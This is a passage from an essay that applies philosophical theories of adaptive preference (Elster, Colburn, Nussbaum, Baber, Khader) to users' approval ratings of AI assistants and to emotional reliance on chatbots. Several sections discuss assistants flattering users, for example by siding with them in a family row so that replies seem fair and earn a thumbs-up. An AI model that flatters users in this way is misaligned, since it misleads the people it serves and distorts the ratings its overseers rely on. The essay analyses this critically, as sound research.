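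A utilitarian who relies only on rankings cannot say whether industrialisation was good, because people prefer whichever society matches their wants at the time. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would see it fall from 10 to 6 and call industrialisation a mistake. Elster finds this unacceptable because he thinks the new wants released people from adaptation to a narrow life, and that a large gain in autonomy can outweigh a small loss of welfare. He remarks that nobody wants to solve social problems with vast doses of tranquillisers. But he does not think that wanting more is always a gain, since the pursuit of goods can become addictive at a later stage.

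Elster admits that his argument has a gap. People may have been frustrated because they had unrealistic hopes, and a utilitarian could reasonably discount frustration that rests on irrational beliefs. The same ambiguity affects his other example, the finding in *The American Soldier* (1949) that frustration over promotion was greater in branches of the US military where the chances of promotion were better. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotion had raised soldiers' hopes too high. Elster suggests that it may instead have led them to stop adapting their desires to poor prospects.

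On Elster's view, a fall in approval can be a good sign. For example, a tenant might be grateful for any answer an assistant gives about a dispute with the landlord. After finally getting through to a housing adviser, the tenant starts giving vague replies lower ratings. The tenant is now less satisfied but has a better idea of what to ask for.

Mongin raises a different objection, that Elster must assume pre-industrial people had preferences about an industrial society they could hardly have imagined. This matters for assistants because Elster's mechanism begins with frustration, and people feel frustrated only about things they know they are missing. A user who has never come across a candid assistant isn't frustrated by the lack of one, so Elster's mechanism does not obviously explain why that user is content. Nussbaum's emphasis on lifelong habit may explain it better.

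### Freedom to do otherwise

Elster offers a test that rules out adaptation, though he doesn't define an autonomous want. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, and is also free not to do it, then, he writes, the want "cannot be shaped by necessity". The person must also know they have this freedom, so someone who could call a free helpline but has never heard of it does not meet the condition.

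Elster says that a want may pass the test and still come from some other "disreputable" mechanism, so passing does not show that the want is autonomous. Failing does not show that the want is adaptive either, since people sometimes like what they would have had to accept anyway. In such cases, he suggests looking at the person's other wants. Someone who wants many things they cannot have evidently does not tend to adjust their wants to what is available, so their liking for what they have to accept is probably genuine.

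Taken literally, the test is too easy for users of assistants to pass, because anyone can close the app. Elster notices a similar problem with consumer goods, which people are always free not to consume, so he relies on probabilities when he turns from freedom to welfare. The more options a person has, and the further their wants go beyond those options, the less likely the options are to have shaped the wants. For a user with a personal problem, being able to close the app matters less than knowing of someone else to ask. Users who like the assistant but still wish they could talk to a doctor are less likely to have adapted than users who wish for nothing more.

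Elster also proposes, tentatively, a formal condition on autonomous preferences. Let P₁ and P₂ stand for a person's strict preferences under two different sets of options. Then for no pair of alternatives x and y should it be the case that

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Under Elster's condition, a change in what is available may make someone indifferent between two options they used to rank, or make them rank two options they were indifferent between, but it should not reverse a ranking. He imagines a free civilian who would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, this person comes to prefer being a guard even to being a free civilian, which violates the condition.

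Mongin shows that this condition conflicts with Elster's own verdict on the Industrial Revolution. People began to want more than they had, which Elster takes as a sign of release from adaptation. But they also reversed their ranking of the old society and the new, which the condition forbids. A change in how a user ranks an assistant against a friend is therefore poor evidence of adaptation by itself. Knowing what alternatives the user had and knew about at the time is more useful.

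### Why Colburn finds the account incomplete

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster cannot explain why. Elster settles for treating autonomy as a "mere residual", meaning whatever is left after removing the desires produced by certain irrational mechanisms, which he lists. Colburn objects that this is circular, because deciding which mechanisms to list requires knowing what is wrong with them, and what is wrong with them is supposed to be that they undermine autonomy.

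The same gap makes it hard to separate adaptation from character planning. In both, people change their wants because they believe their options are limited. Elster condemns only adaptation, so he needs a principled way to tell them apart. Colburn finds three possible distinctions in Elster's text and rejects them all.

Elster distinguishes adaptation from character planning partly on the grounds that adaptation is a purely causal process, while people direct character planning themselves. But planning has causes too, unless planners are exempt from physical causation, and Elster offers no argument that they are.

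Another proposed distinction is that adaptation is unconscious and planning is conscious. This draws the line in the wrong place, because people form most of their preferences unconsciously. Hardly anyone deliberately develops a desire for dinner or sleep, and it would be absurd to count these desires as threats to autonomy.

Colburn takes most seriously the proposal that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas planners are guided by preferences about their own preferences. This proposal fits a family of theories, often called hierarchical, that goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A smoker may have a first-order preference for a cigarette and a higher-order preference to be rid of that first preference. Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on first-order preferences and to accept or change them in light of higher-order ones. On this view, adaptation would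 be bad when it leaves people with preferences they would reject on reflection.

Marilyn Friedman's case of the obedient wife is a problem for this view. A woman has grown up to believe that she should obey her husband. She strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but she has a strong higher-order preference not to have such disobedient wishes. According to the hierarchical theory, she becomes more autonomous if she brings her wish about the dishes into line with her higher-order preference. Friedman and Colburn share the intuition that her resistance to the dishes may be more autonomous than her preference for obedience. Colburn adds that her ideal of obedience may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers little to independent women. The proposed distinction would still have to classify the loss of her resistance as character planning, because a higher-order preference directed it.

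He also describes the reverse case, in which a person who is always hungry consciously cultivates a taste for cheap food to get more of it. A strong first-order desire directs the change, yet this looks like a clear example of planning. More fundamentally, Colburn thinks the hierarchical theory doesn't explain why higher-order preferences should have authority at all.

A company would face the same problem if it asked users whether, on reflection, they are glad they liked a reply, because the assistant may have shaped the standards they use to answer.

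### Colburn's repair

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Deciding for oneself has two conditions. The endorsement condition requires that a person would judge their ends valuable if they reflected on them, whether or not they have actually done so. For example, a talented pianist who becomes a geneticist may never have weighed music against curing cancer, but could explain the choice if asked. The independence condition requires that the person's reflection be free from anything that undermines their deciding for themselves.

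On this account, covert influence undermines independence. An influence is covert if it could not explain a person's preference if the person were aware of it. Colburn takes his main example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and people in the audience want ice cream at the interval. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. If they learned about the advertisements, they might still want ice cream, but the explanation would have to change. They would either find an independent reason for wanting it or disown the want and experience it as an unwelcome craving.

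In Crisp's other example, an advertisement with no hidden images creates an unconscious link between a cosmetic called Pongo Peach and a desire for adventure. A customer says that she buys it to look good. The advertisement works only while she is unaware of how it influences her, since she would laugh if the company openly asked whether she had a sense of adventure and should therefore buy this brand.

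An onlooker can usually explain someone's commitment partly by repeating the reason that person would give, for instance that they play the harp because they think playing it well is worthwhile. When the influence is covert, the person's own reason is not part of the explanation. The fox says that the grapes are sour, but he could not go on believing this if he knew that his only reason was that he could not reach them. Colburn concludes that adaptation is always covert, while character planning never is, because the planner knows what they are doing and why. Even someone who asks an expert in covert persuasion to change their desires has made that decision openly. A user who asks an assistant to help them stop pining for an ex would be in the same position.

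This line is probably too sharp. Breakey points to people who tell themselves to grow up, or who burn their old photographs after a break-up. They are partly aware that they are talking themselves out of a desire, but they are not practising anything like Stoic self-discipline. Breakey thinks that much of this everyday adaptation is sensible and at least partly autonomous. Fully conscious adaptation can also be troubling. People with hardly any options may deliberately try to extinguish the desires that make them unhappy, which the philosopher David Zimmerman calls self-abnegation. Nothing about this is covert, yet it is hard to regard as autonomous. Colburn can accept such cases because he claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, not that it is sufficient. So an approval rating could pass his test without reflecting an autonomous preference.

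### What should happen when alternatives return

In Elster's account, people adapt their preferences when something is out of reach, but an assistant usually adds to their options. People who could already ask a friend, a doctor or an online forum can still do so, and can now ask the assistant too. Most users therefore have no reason to adapt in Elster's sense, however much they like the replies. Adaptation is likely mainly among those who believe they have no one else to ask, for example because they are awake at three in the morning, cannot pay for a therapist, or are too ashamed of a debt to mention it to their family.

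In Elster's account, preferences adapt to the options a person believes they have, and an assistant could help produce that belief. For example, a user who accepts an assistant's verdict that their partner is toxic may conclude that there is no point in talking to the partner, and then adapt to having only the assistant. The user does this adapting themselves, even though the assistant's flattery or bad judgement led to it.

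Elster's account predicts that users who have adapted will speak poorly of what they cannot have. They may say that friends only judge you, or that all therapists are useless. If a trustworthy friend or an affordable therapist then becomes available, their scorn should fade and their approval of the assistant should fall with it. The fading scorn is the more direct prediction, because users who press thumbs-up are rating a reply, not comparing it with what a friend would have said, so they could stop scorning therapists and still press thumbs-up.

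A fall in approval after a user starts seeing a therapist would not by itself prove that the user had adapted, because they may simply have learned that therapy works better for them. The difference should show if the therapist becomes unavailable again. A user who had adapted should go back to scorning therapy and praising the assistant, whereas one who had learned something should still know that therapy is better for them. Elster also notes that people whose options change sometimes adapt all over again, so a user might become as uncritical of the new therapist as they were of the assistant. Wanting something more than either could offer would be a better sign that the user had been released from adaptation.

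This effect would hardly show in company-wide figures. Suppose that 10 per cent of users believe they have no one else to ask and give a thumbs-up 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for everyone else. If all the isolated users found someone to talk to and their approval fell to 80 per cent, overall approval would fall only from 81 to 80 per cent. Because the prediction concerns a minority of users, a company would need to know who they are to test it.

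### What should happen when users see the flattery

Colburn's version applies to many more users, because flattery can be covert even for people with plenty of friends. A user might tell an assistant about a row with their sister. The assistant says the user was right to walk out, and the user gives the reply a thumbs-up because it seems fair. It seems fair mainly because it takes the user's side. Cheng and colleagues found that some people describe sycophantic replies as objective or honest. The user then learns that the assistant would have told the sister she was right too.

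If the influence was covert, a user who learns of it cannot go on approving of the reply on the same grounds. They may withdraw their approval or keep it for a different reason, perhaps that they needed comfort that evening or that the assistant helped them word an apology. They may also still feel warmly about the reply but no longer trust that feeling, as the cinema audience might with their craving for ice cream. Colburn's account excludes only the case in which the user accepts that the reply seemed fair entirely because of flattery and still considers it fair for that reason.

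So the number of thumbs-up may barely change after such a discovery. Users may keep the same rating for new reasons or for their old ones, and we can distinguish the two cases only by knowing those reasons. Some users will not believe the explanation, or will think it applies to other people. Their ratings don't test the prediction, because they have not become aware of the influence.

The prediction may be true by definition. Colburn calls an influence covert only if it could not survive awareness, so if users' approval did survive for the same reasons, he could reply that the influence had not been covert. To make the prediction testable, researchers would have to specify in advance which kinds of flattery they consider covert. If users then learned how the flattery worked and still approved for the same reasons, Colburn's account would give no grounds for doubting their approval. Some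 people knowingly enjoy flattery, and a user who says "it always takes my side, and I like that" is not under covert influence, though the advice may be flawed in other ways.

Approval that began badly may also deserve respect if the user now has new reasons for it. Breakey describes Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make money from her talent. As an adult, free of her parents, she loves the game and would feel its loss deeply. The philosopher Donald Bruckner, whose argument Breakey reports, holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. On that view, a user who learns about the flattery and still values the conversation, though perhaps not for the reason they first gave, has a preference worth counting.

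The table sets these predictions beside those for a user whose approval rests on experience of the alternatives.

| Event | Approval adapted to a lack of alternatives | Approval resting on unnoticed flattery | Approval resting on experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else to ask becomes available | Falls | Stays, unless the other person exposes the flattery | Stays |
| That person becomes unavailable again | Rises | Stays | Stays |
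| The user learns why they approved | Ends, or continues on new grounds | Ends, or continues on new grounds | Continues on the same grounds |

Suppose a user has good friends to ask, knows that the assistant tends to agree, and is still glad to let it write every difficult message. Neither author's account gives a reason to worry about this user, who has not adapted to a lack of options and is not under covert influence. If something is wrong, it must be in what the user no longer does or can no longer do, which is what Nussbaum would examine.

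## What does Nussbaum's account predict about satisfied users?

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum argues that people can be content while they lack things that any decent life requires, and that their contentment is then poor evidence of how well off they are. *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) is a shorter version of the argument. Nussbaum would ask whether a user who hands over every difficult message could still write to a friend without help if they wanted to, and whether they still work out for themselves what they want from the friendship.

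### Three cases from India

Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, which came with leaving her own family and depending on a man. Nussbaum writes that she did not have the idea that her husband was violating her rights. She later left him, and now helps other women report violence to the police.

Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children. She also did all the housework. She didn't object to her treatment at work or at home, because she saw it as simply how things were, and she wasted no energy wishing for anything else.

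In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They began to protest before they were in decent health, so anyone who counted complaints would have concluded that the programme had made things worse.

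Nussbaum thinks such women have to take two steps, seeing that their situation is bad and seeing themselves as citizens with a right to something better. Vasanti took the first step long before the second, while Jayamma and the villagers had at first taken neither. A user of an assistant could also take only the first step. They may notice that they no longer decide anything without asking it, and regret this, but still see no grounds for complaint.

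### Why contentment cannot settle the matter

Nussbaum discusses a political version of subjective welfarism, which holds that all existing preferences count equally and that social choices should be based on some sum of them. She grants that the view starts from respect for people and their choices. But it implies that Jayamma's wages should stay as they are because she accepts them, and that the village needs no clean water because nobody has asked for any.

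Laws and customs also shape what people want, so those wants cannot independently justify the laws and customs. Nussbaum borrows an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People value an object more when they own it and might have to give it up than when they could buy it, so how a society distributes goods affects how much people want them.

Amartya Sen, the economist whose work on capabilities Nussbaum develops, adds that if a person cannot get enough nourishment, that matters in itself and not only because the person minds it. Someone who had adapted completely to hunger would still be underfed.

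Nussbaum mainly objects to using preferences to choose basic political principles, and she allows that appeals to preference may be valuable elsewhere. No one proposes using approval ratings to choose such principles. But she thinks preferences are a bad measure of quality of life for the same reasons, and a company that treats approval as a sign of welfare is using it to measure quality of life.

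### Why better information is not enough

Defenders of preference satisfaction usually answer that only informed preferences should count. The economist Christopher Bliss allows experts to correct people who do not realise how ill they are, a correction Nussbaum compares to giving someone eyeglasses. Another economist, John Harsanyi, counts only a person's "true" preferences, which are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice.

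Vasanti was terrified of what would happen if she left, and Jayamma was used to thinking that unequal control of money was women's lot, so neither seems well placed to choose. A theorist who asks what they would choose without fear, hierarchy or low self-worth has already assumed that security, equality and self-respect are good for people, so the answer no longer depends on preferences alone.

The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to avoid this by using only facts and logic. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, people repeatedly confront their desires with the available information, and the desires that survive count as rational. Brandt expected the process to remove a dislike of rubbish collecting or of marriage across racial lines, because people pick up such attitudes from their culture rather than experience. Nussbaum replies that people also learn from their culture to hate cruelty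 and to care about the poor. A method that removed every attitude learned this way would also remove some that Brandt wanted to keep.

In Nussbaum's own example of a good change in preferences, members of SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in Ahmedabad, make videos of poor women doing things such as working in health care. Women who watch them gain confidence as well as information about what is possible. Other videos could teach women to hide at home or accept violence, and nobody would call that a discovery of their true preferences. Nussbaum concludes that people can tell the two kinds of change apart only because they already think self-respect and economic independence are good.

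The same difficulty affects any attempt to correct an approval rating by imagining what an informed user would say. Suppose a user has believed since childhood that their own judgement is worthless, and still trusts the assistant's verdict more than their own after learning that it agrees with nearly everyone. This user may not be missing any facts, so anyone who discounts their approval has to hold that some trust in one's own judgement is good for a person.

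### How her criterion differs from Elster's

Nussbaum thinks Elster condemns some harmless adjustments. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, and are probably better off for it. She herself once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. People drop such ambitions because they cannot fulfil them, often without deliberate planning, so their new preferences form in the same way as the fox's. Elster's preferred examples, such as people under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality, seem worse because people have a right to equality. In Nussbaum's view, he needs a theory of justice to explain the difference and does not supply one.

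Elster's account also leaves out people who never wanted the thing they lack. Sen includes them, and his evidence is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In it, 45.6 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. If the survey had included equal numbers of each, widows would have made up only about 5 per cent of those who reported ill or indifferent health, so a relief agency that relied on these reports would mostly have helped the men.

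Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, observes that Nussbaum never clearly defines an adaptive preference. In practice, though, Nussbaum gives no weight to a habitual preference for going without a central capability, and full weight to an equally habitual preference for having one. She therefore cares more about what a person has grown used to doing without than about how the preference formed.

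| Case | Elster | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|
| A short man stops wanting to be a basketball star | Adaptive, if the wish faded without his noticing | No cause for concern |
| A villager has never had clean water and does not ask for it | Not a clear case, since she gave up no earlier wish | A serious deprivation |
| An isolated user decides that friends are useless anyway | Adaptive | A concern, because friendship is a central good |
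| A user with good friends is happy to let an assistant make all their moral judgements | Not adaptive | A concern if they can no longer judge for themselves |

### The list of capabilities

A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something that a dignified human life requires. Nussbaum lists ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment, which includes political participation and property.

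Practical reason and affiliation are the capabilities most relevant to conversations about personal problems. Practical reason is the ability to form a conception of what is good and to reflect critically on one's life plan. Affiliation covers living with other people, caring about them, and having the social conditions for self-respect.

Having a capability requires both an inner ability and circumstances in which the person can use it. A user has lost part of the capability for affiliation if they can write a heartfelt apology but have nobody left to send it to, or if they have many friends but no longer know how to apologise.

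For Nussbaum, the political goal is to give people capabilities, which they remain free not to use. She describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil and wanted to return to it, but vehemently opposed a campaign to make veiling compulsory. Khala did not want to take the choice away from others. By the same standard, a user who lets an assistant write birthday greetings has lost nothing important if they could write the greetings themselves but prefer not to.

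### What Nussbaum still learns from desire

Nussbaum also rejects the opposite extreme, which she calls platonism, the view that what people want makes no difference. She thinks desire is an intelligent part of a person and deserves respect. People's desires help her work out what belongs on the list, and they give some support to the finished list.

Property rights are Nussbaum's best example. She had given them little prominence, partly because she associated them with American libertarians who oppose redistribution. Women in India told her how much holding land in their own names mattered to them, and she concluded that her earlier view was muddled. But she gives most weight to what people want when they are informed, treated as equals and free from intimidation, and she does not treat even those desires as decisive.

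She also thinks it matters which way preferences move. Women who learn to read value it and do not want to undo the change, and the same seems true of better sanitation and of standing up to violence. But people who have grown used to contact with nature can also get used to living without it, so she is less sure that it belongs on the list.

So Nussbaum would still use approval ratings. She would be interested in a sudden fall in approval among people who had just gained a new ability, or in delight that lasted after they had tried living with and without it. She would give much less weight to a rating from someone who has known only one way of living.

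### What this implies for approval ratings

If Nussbaum is right, approval reveals little about whether a user's practical reason or affiliation is secure, partly because users rate single replies or conversations, while a capability is what a person can do across their life. Suppose an assistant writes 200 messages for a user over a year. Each may be tactful and deserve its thumbs-up, yet by the end the user may be unable to write one alone. Even honest ratings of every conversation would miss this loss, because no single conversation contains it.

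Sen's survey suggests that satisfaction can also be higher among people who are worse off. People who expect little may approve of a reply that others would find dismissive, while people used to excellent advice may reject an adequate reply. Approval would then be highest among those with the least. The survey compared women's and men's answers about their health, so it shows that this pattern is possible but not that it occurs with AI assistants.

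Nussbaum's account also predicts that users can stay satisfied without coming to feel regret. In Elster's account, people stop scorning what was out of reach once they can have it. But someone who has never learned to want a thing may not reach for it when it becomes available, and someone who has not taken Nussbaum's second step may see the loss without resenting it. Regret was rare in the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, but this cannot confirm the prediction, because regret would also be rare if most of those conversations did no damage.

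Information alone may not change how users feel. Colburn's account implies that people who recognize how they were influenced must give up their approval or find new grounds for it. Nussbaum describes a man who understands what is happening but does not act, the narrator of Rabindranath Tagore's story "Haimanti". He loves his young wife and knows that his family's cruelty is destroying her health. He could take her away, but his father shouts at him and he does nothing, and she dies. Looking back, he says that centuries of teaching about a husband's duty run in his blood. Nussbaum concludes that some people are their habits, with no autonomous self underneath. The husband's habits also protect his position, which gives him little reason to be discontented. An assistant that spares its user an hour of uncomfortable thinking offers a similar but smaller advantage.

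But the husband is fictional, and Nussbaum's real cases partly suggest the opposite. She reports that women in self-help groups came to want employment rights, property rights and clean water within a few weeks. Her account therefore doesn't predict that satisfied users' preferences will be hard to change, but it does predict that practice, encouragement and the example of others in the same position will change them more than a bare fact, such as a notice that the assistant tends to agree with people.

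Nussbaum's account also predicts that people who regain a central capability should not want to lose it again, whereas Elster's adapted user would go back to praising the assistant as soon as the alternative disappeared. This is difficult to test because a user who recovers the ability to handle a quarrel alone and then returns to the assistant has given up a practice, but perhaps not the capability. Nussbaum could treat this case as she treats women who return to the veil.

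The women in Nussbaum's and Sen's examples have also been habituated for longer than most current users, because family and society trained them from childhood. Adults who began using ChatGPT in their thirties learned to argue, apologise and make up their minds without it, and they can remember doing so. Lifelong habituation better describes people who grow up with assistants. It may also describe adults who learned early in life to distrust their own judgement and now defer to an assistant as they once deferred to a parent or husband. The assistant did not create their adaptation, but it may help maintain it.

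### A conflict with the user's own values

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by false beliefs and departures from a person's own values. Nussbaum's list does not depend on what each person values, so the two standards can give different results.

Jayamma may pass Sharma and colleagues' test. She was probably right that pay at the kiln would not change, and if she sincerely accepted the division of labour at home, she was acting on her own values. Her lack of other options would not affect the result. Nussbaum would say that Jayamma lacked several central capabilities, even if her actions fit her beliefs and values.

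The standards can also conflict over good advice. If Jayamma had asked an assistant about her marriage, it might have told her that she had a right to a fair share of the household's income. Nussbaum counts it as progress when women learn this. For Sharma and colleagues, the same reply could be disempowering, depending on what Jayamma valued beneath her acceptance. But if Nussbaum is right that some people have no deeper values beneath their habits, Jayamma may not have had any either.

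The disagreement narrows when a user hands over all moral judgement to an assistant. Practical reason is on Nussbaum's list, so she could not approve of an assistant that left users unable to form their own opinions, even if it gave them excellent ones. She also thinks people's views are most reliable when they discuss them as equals, without intimidation, which is quite different from accepting an assistant's verdict.

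Researchers who rely on the user's own values avoid imposing Nussbaum's list on anyone, but they cannot criticise an adaptation that the user fully accepts. Researchers who use the list can criticise such an adaptation, but they would have to know how the user lives away from the assistant and defend the list to users who reject it.

### Were the women making the best of bad options?

The philosopher H. E. Baber denies that these women had deformed preferences. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), she distinguishes a desire, which critics of utilitarianism treat as a felt craving, from a preference, which is a disposition to choose one thing over another given adequate information. People can lose a desire and keep the preference. Baber says that as a dieter she no longer craves bread and cheese, but she would still choose them over tofu if they did not make her gain weight.

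On this view Vasanti's ranking was always the same:

1. a home without beatings,
2. a home with occasional beatings,
3. no beatings but no home.

Vasanti believed, with good reason, that her best option was closed, so she chose the next best. When her family unexpectedly took her back, she left her husband. Jayamma would have preferred a better job, but since none was on offer, she preferred doing a bad job without constant anger to doing it angry. The villagers in Andhra Pradesh had wanted clean water all along, and the programme taught them that they could get it.

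Baber contrasts Nussbaum's women, who took better options when they appeared, with people whose preferences probably did change. In 1973, robbers held several employees hostage in a Stockholm bank. Some of the hostages grew attached to their captors and did not readily take the chance to escape. One begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers.

Baber's argument is strongest for Vasanti, who hated the violence throughout. It is harder to assess for the villagers, because the programme gave them information and encouragement together. Offering them clean water without trying to change their outlook would have been a better test. If they had accepted at once, as Baber expects, we would have little reason to think that habit had altered their preferences.

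Baber also has to define "adequate information" broadly. Surveys found that the share of women in Nigeria who thought a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. Baber suggests that many respondents were reporting their community's rules rather than their own moral views, and that they learned to separate the two as they heard about other ways of life. This may be right, and users who give a thumbs-up may similarly be reporting that a reply is what they expect from an assistant. But if informed people must also know about other moral codes, Nussbaum can ask, as she asked Harsanyi, which codes they need to hear about and in what frame of mind.

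*When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate position after receiving small loans that were supposed to free them from it. The chapter argues that neither Nussbaum's account nor Baber's explains this preference satisfactorily, and proposes an explanation based on people's need for recognition from others.

Baber defends preference satisfaction, but her account doesn't support the idea that a high approval rating shows a user is doing well. She points out that people prefer every state of affairs to some worse one. A lonely user who approves of an assistant at three in the morning may mean only that it is better than lying awake. Baber would look for options the user lacks but would rank higher, such as a doctor they could afford. Nussbaum would also ask whether the user had lost, or never acquired, the confidence to want those options.

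### Paternalism and respect

Baber calls the language of deformed preferences "patronizing and insulting" because it suggests that poverty has damaged women's minds and that they need outsiders to fix them, when they mostly need money and good public services. Terlazzo likewise argues that Nussbaum's account does not show people full respect as moral agents. A company that overrode its users' ratings on the grounds that it knew better would invite the same complaint.

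Nussbaum answers that her list protects people's freedom to choose. A state can require everyone to respect freedom of conscience without telling anyone which religion to practise. In the same way, it can secure education or property rights for all and leave people free to make mistakes with them. If every existing preference helped decide which freedoms deserve protection, a majority could take those freedoms away.

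She also denies that outsiders invented the idea of adaptive preferences. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, wrote from a British prison that Indians had come to accept British rule as natural and developed the outlook of servants in a country house. He thought independence began with recognising this. Her reply is persuasive when people reach this judgement about themselves, but less so when an aid worker or a company reaches it for them.

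Begon, a political philosopher, thinks the charge of disrespect confuses two meanings of "adaptive preference". The term can mean that a preference is irrational and a bad guide to the person's own interests, or only that it is a bad guide to what society owes the person, which need not be an insult. Jayamma's acceptance of low pay can be sensible without being evidence that the pay is fair. Similarly, an analyst can doubt that a thumbs-up is evidence of benefit without thinking less of the person who gave it.

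### Khader's alternative

The philosopher Serene Khader accepts that some preferences conflict with a good life, but rejects the view that people who hold them lack autonomy. Khader (2009) argues that this view picks out the wrong preferences and guides public institutions poorly. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, she explains why the view is politically dangerous. People usually defer to someone's decision about their own life because it is that person's own. If oppressed people's decisions are not really theirs, others have little reason to ask about them.

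Khader gives the example of a girl who leaves school to marry. Policymakers may assume that she has low aspirations and try to raise them. But she may be escaping violence at school, or she may have correctly worked out that girls who finish can't get decent jobs and that marriage offers some security. Forcing her to stay could leave her worse off. Khader thinks early school leaving should end, but she also thinks this girl may be making a sound decision.

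Khader gives her own definition in a 2011 book. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of that book, a preference is adaptive for Khader if

1. it is inconsistent with basic flourishing,
2. the person formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and
3. observers believe the person might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

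The definition does not require the preference to be irrational or unconscious, and Khader avoids saying that the bad conditions caused it. She also thinks people with such preferences fail to seek their own good only in some respects. A woman who eats last at family meals may bargain hard at the market. Someone who asks an assistant to settle every quarrel with a partner may trust their own judgment about everything at work.

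Khader warns against three mistakes that observers of satisfied users could also make. They may treat a choice among bad options as a sign of what someone wants most, for example by assuming that a user prefers an assistant to a therapist when the therapist has no free appointments. They may overlook a forced trade-off between goods, as when a user lets the assistant write a message to a violent ex because safety matters more that day than self-expression. And they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living for a deprived one. Someone whose disability makes writing slow might use an assistant for every message and have a richer social life as a result.

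To avoid these mistakes, Khader recommends starting from a vague, minimal idea of flourishing and working out with the people concerned what it means in their lives and what should change. In this approach, which she calls deliberative perfectionism, what people say is essential evidence, but their first answer is not final. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides very little of this evidence, because it gives no reasons and doesn't let the user explain what else was available.

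The reviewer accepts much of this but doubts the argument about autonomy. Telling people that their preferences are not autonomous may be disrespectful or ineffective, but that does not show that the preferences are autonomous. The reviewer also asks why Khader calls a preference adaptive when a person has merely chosen well among bad options, because in that case nothing is wrong with the preference itself.

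Khader admits that people who do not want to flourish, even after discussion, are a difficult case for her. A user might discuss their reliance on an assistant, spend some months making their own decisions, and still want the assistant to make them all. Nussbaum would allow this as long as the user could go back to making their own decisions.

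## Does using an assistant change what people want?

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 followed people through several weeks of regular conversation with an AI assistant. People who talked to it about personal matters, or whose assistant was warm or agreeable, ended up more inclined to take their problems to an AI. It is less clear what had changed in them, though most of the evidence fits the simple explanation that they had learned what an assistant can do. But some people grew sadder about parting with an assistant even as they found it less engaging, which fits that explanation less well.

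### Three ways a choice can change

Preference shaping is a change in what a user wants caused by using the assistant. But a user can also turn to an assistant more often even if what they want hasn't changed, because they have changed their mind about how well the assistant, or their friends, can provide it.

Suppose a user wants understanding and candour from a confidant, and scores a friend and an assistant out of ten on both qualities. Each confidant's overall score is a weighted average of their two scores, and all the numbers are invented.

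| | Weight of understanding to candour | Friend (understanding, candour) | Assistant (understanding, candour) | Friend's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 1 | 6, 8 | 6, 2 | 3 |
| Higher opinion of the assistant | 1 to 1 | 6, 8 | 8, 2 | 2 |
| Lower opinion of the friend | 1 to 1 | 4, 8 | 6, 2 | 2 |
| Less interest in candour | 2 to 1 | 6, 8 | 6, 2 | 2 |

The friend's lead falls from three points to two in each of the last three rows, so asking users only whom they would rather talk to could not distinguish these cases. Only the bottom row is preference shaping. The other two, a higher opinion of the assistant and a lower opinion of the friend, are changes of belief. The user has learned something if the new belief is true and has been misled if it is false.

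### Where people say they would take a problem

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised experiment run with OpenAI. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. One group was told to discuss personal topics, another non-personal topics, and a third could talk about anything.

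The policy paper *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among people assigned personal conversations, the preference for human support fell by 10.3 per cent and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 per cent. The fuller account, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), shows that these are percentage points. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could tick more than one option from a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference.

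| Assigned topics | Ticked the chatbot, day 1 and day 28 | Ticked a human, day 1 and day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, then 43.2% | 82.6%, then 72.3% |
| Participant's choice | 24.9%, then 34.4% | 80.5%, then 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, then 19.0% | 83.1%, then 81.6% |

Even after a month of personal conversations, far more people ticked a human than ticked the chatbot. That group's final figures for the two options add up to 115.5 per cent, so at least 15.5 per cent ticked both. The fall in the human figure is the more surprising change, because people could add the chatbot without removing a human. But some who stopped ticking a human may have moved to "no preference", which is a much milder change than no longer wanting a human.

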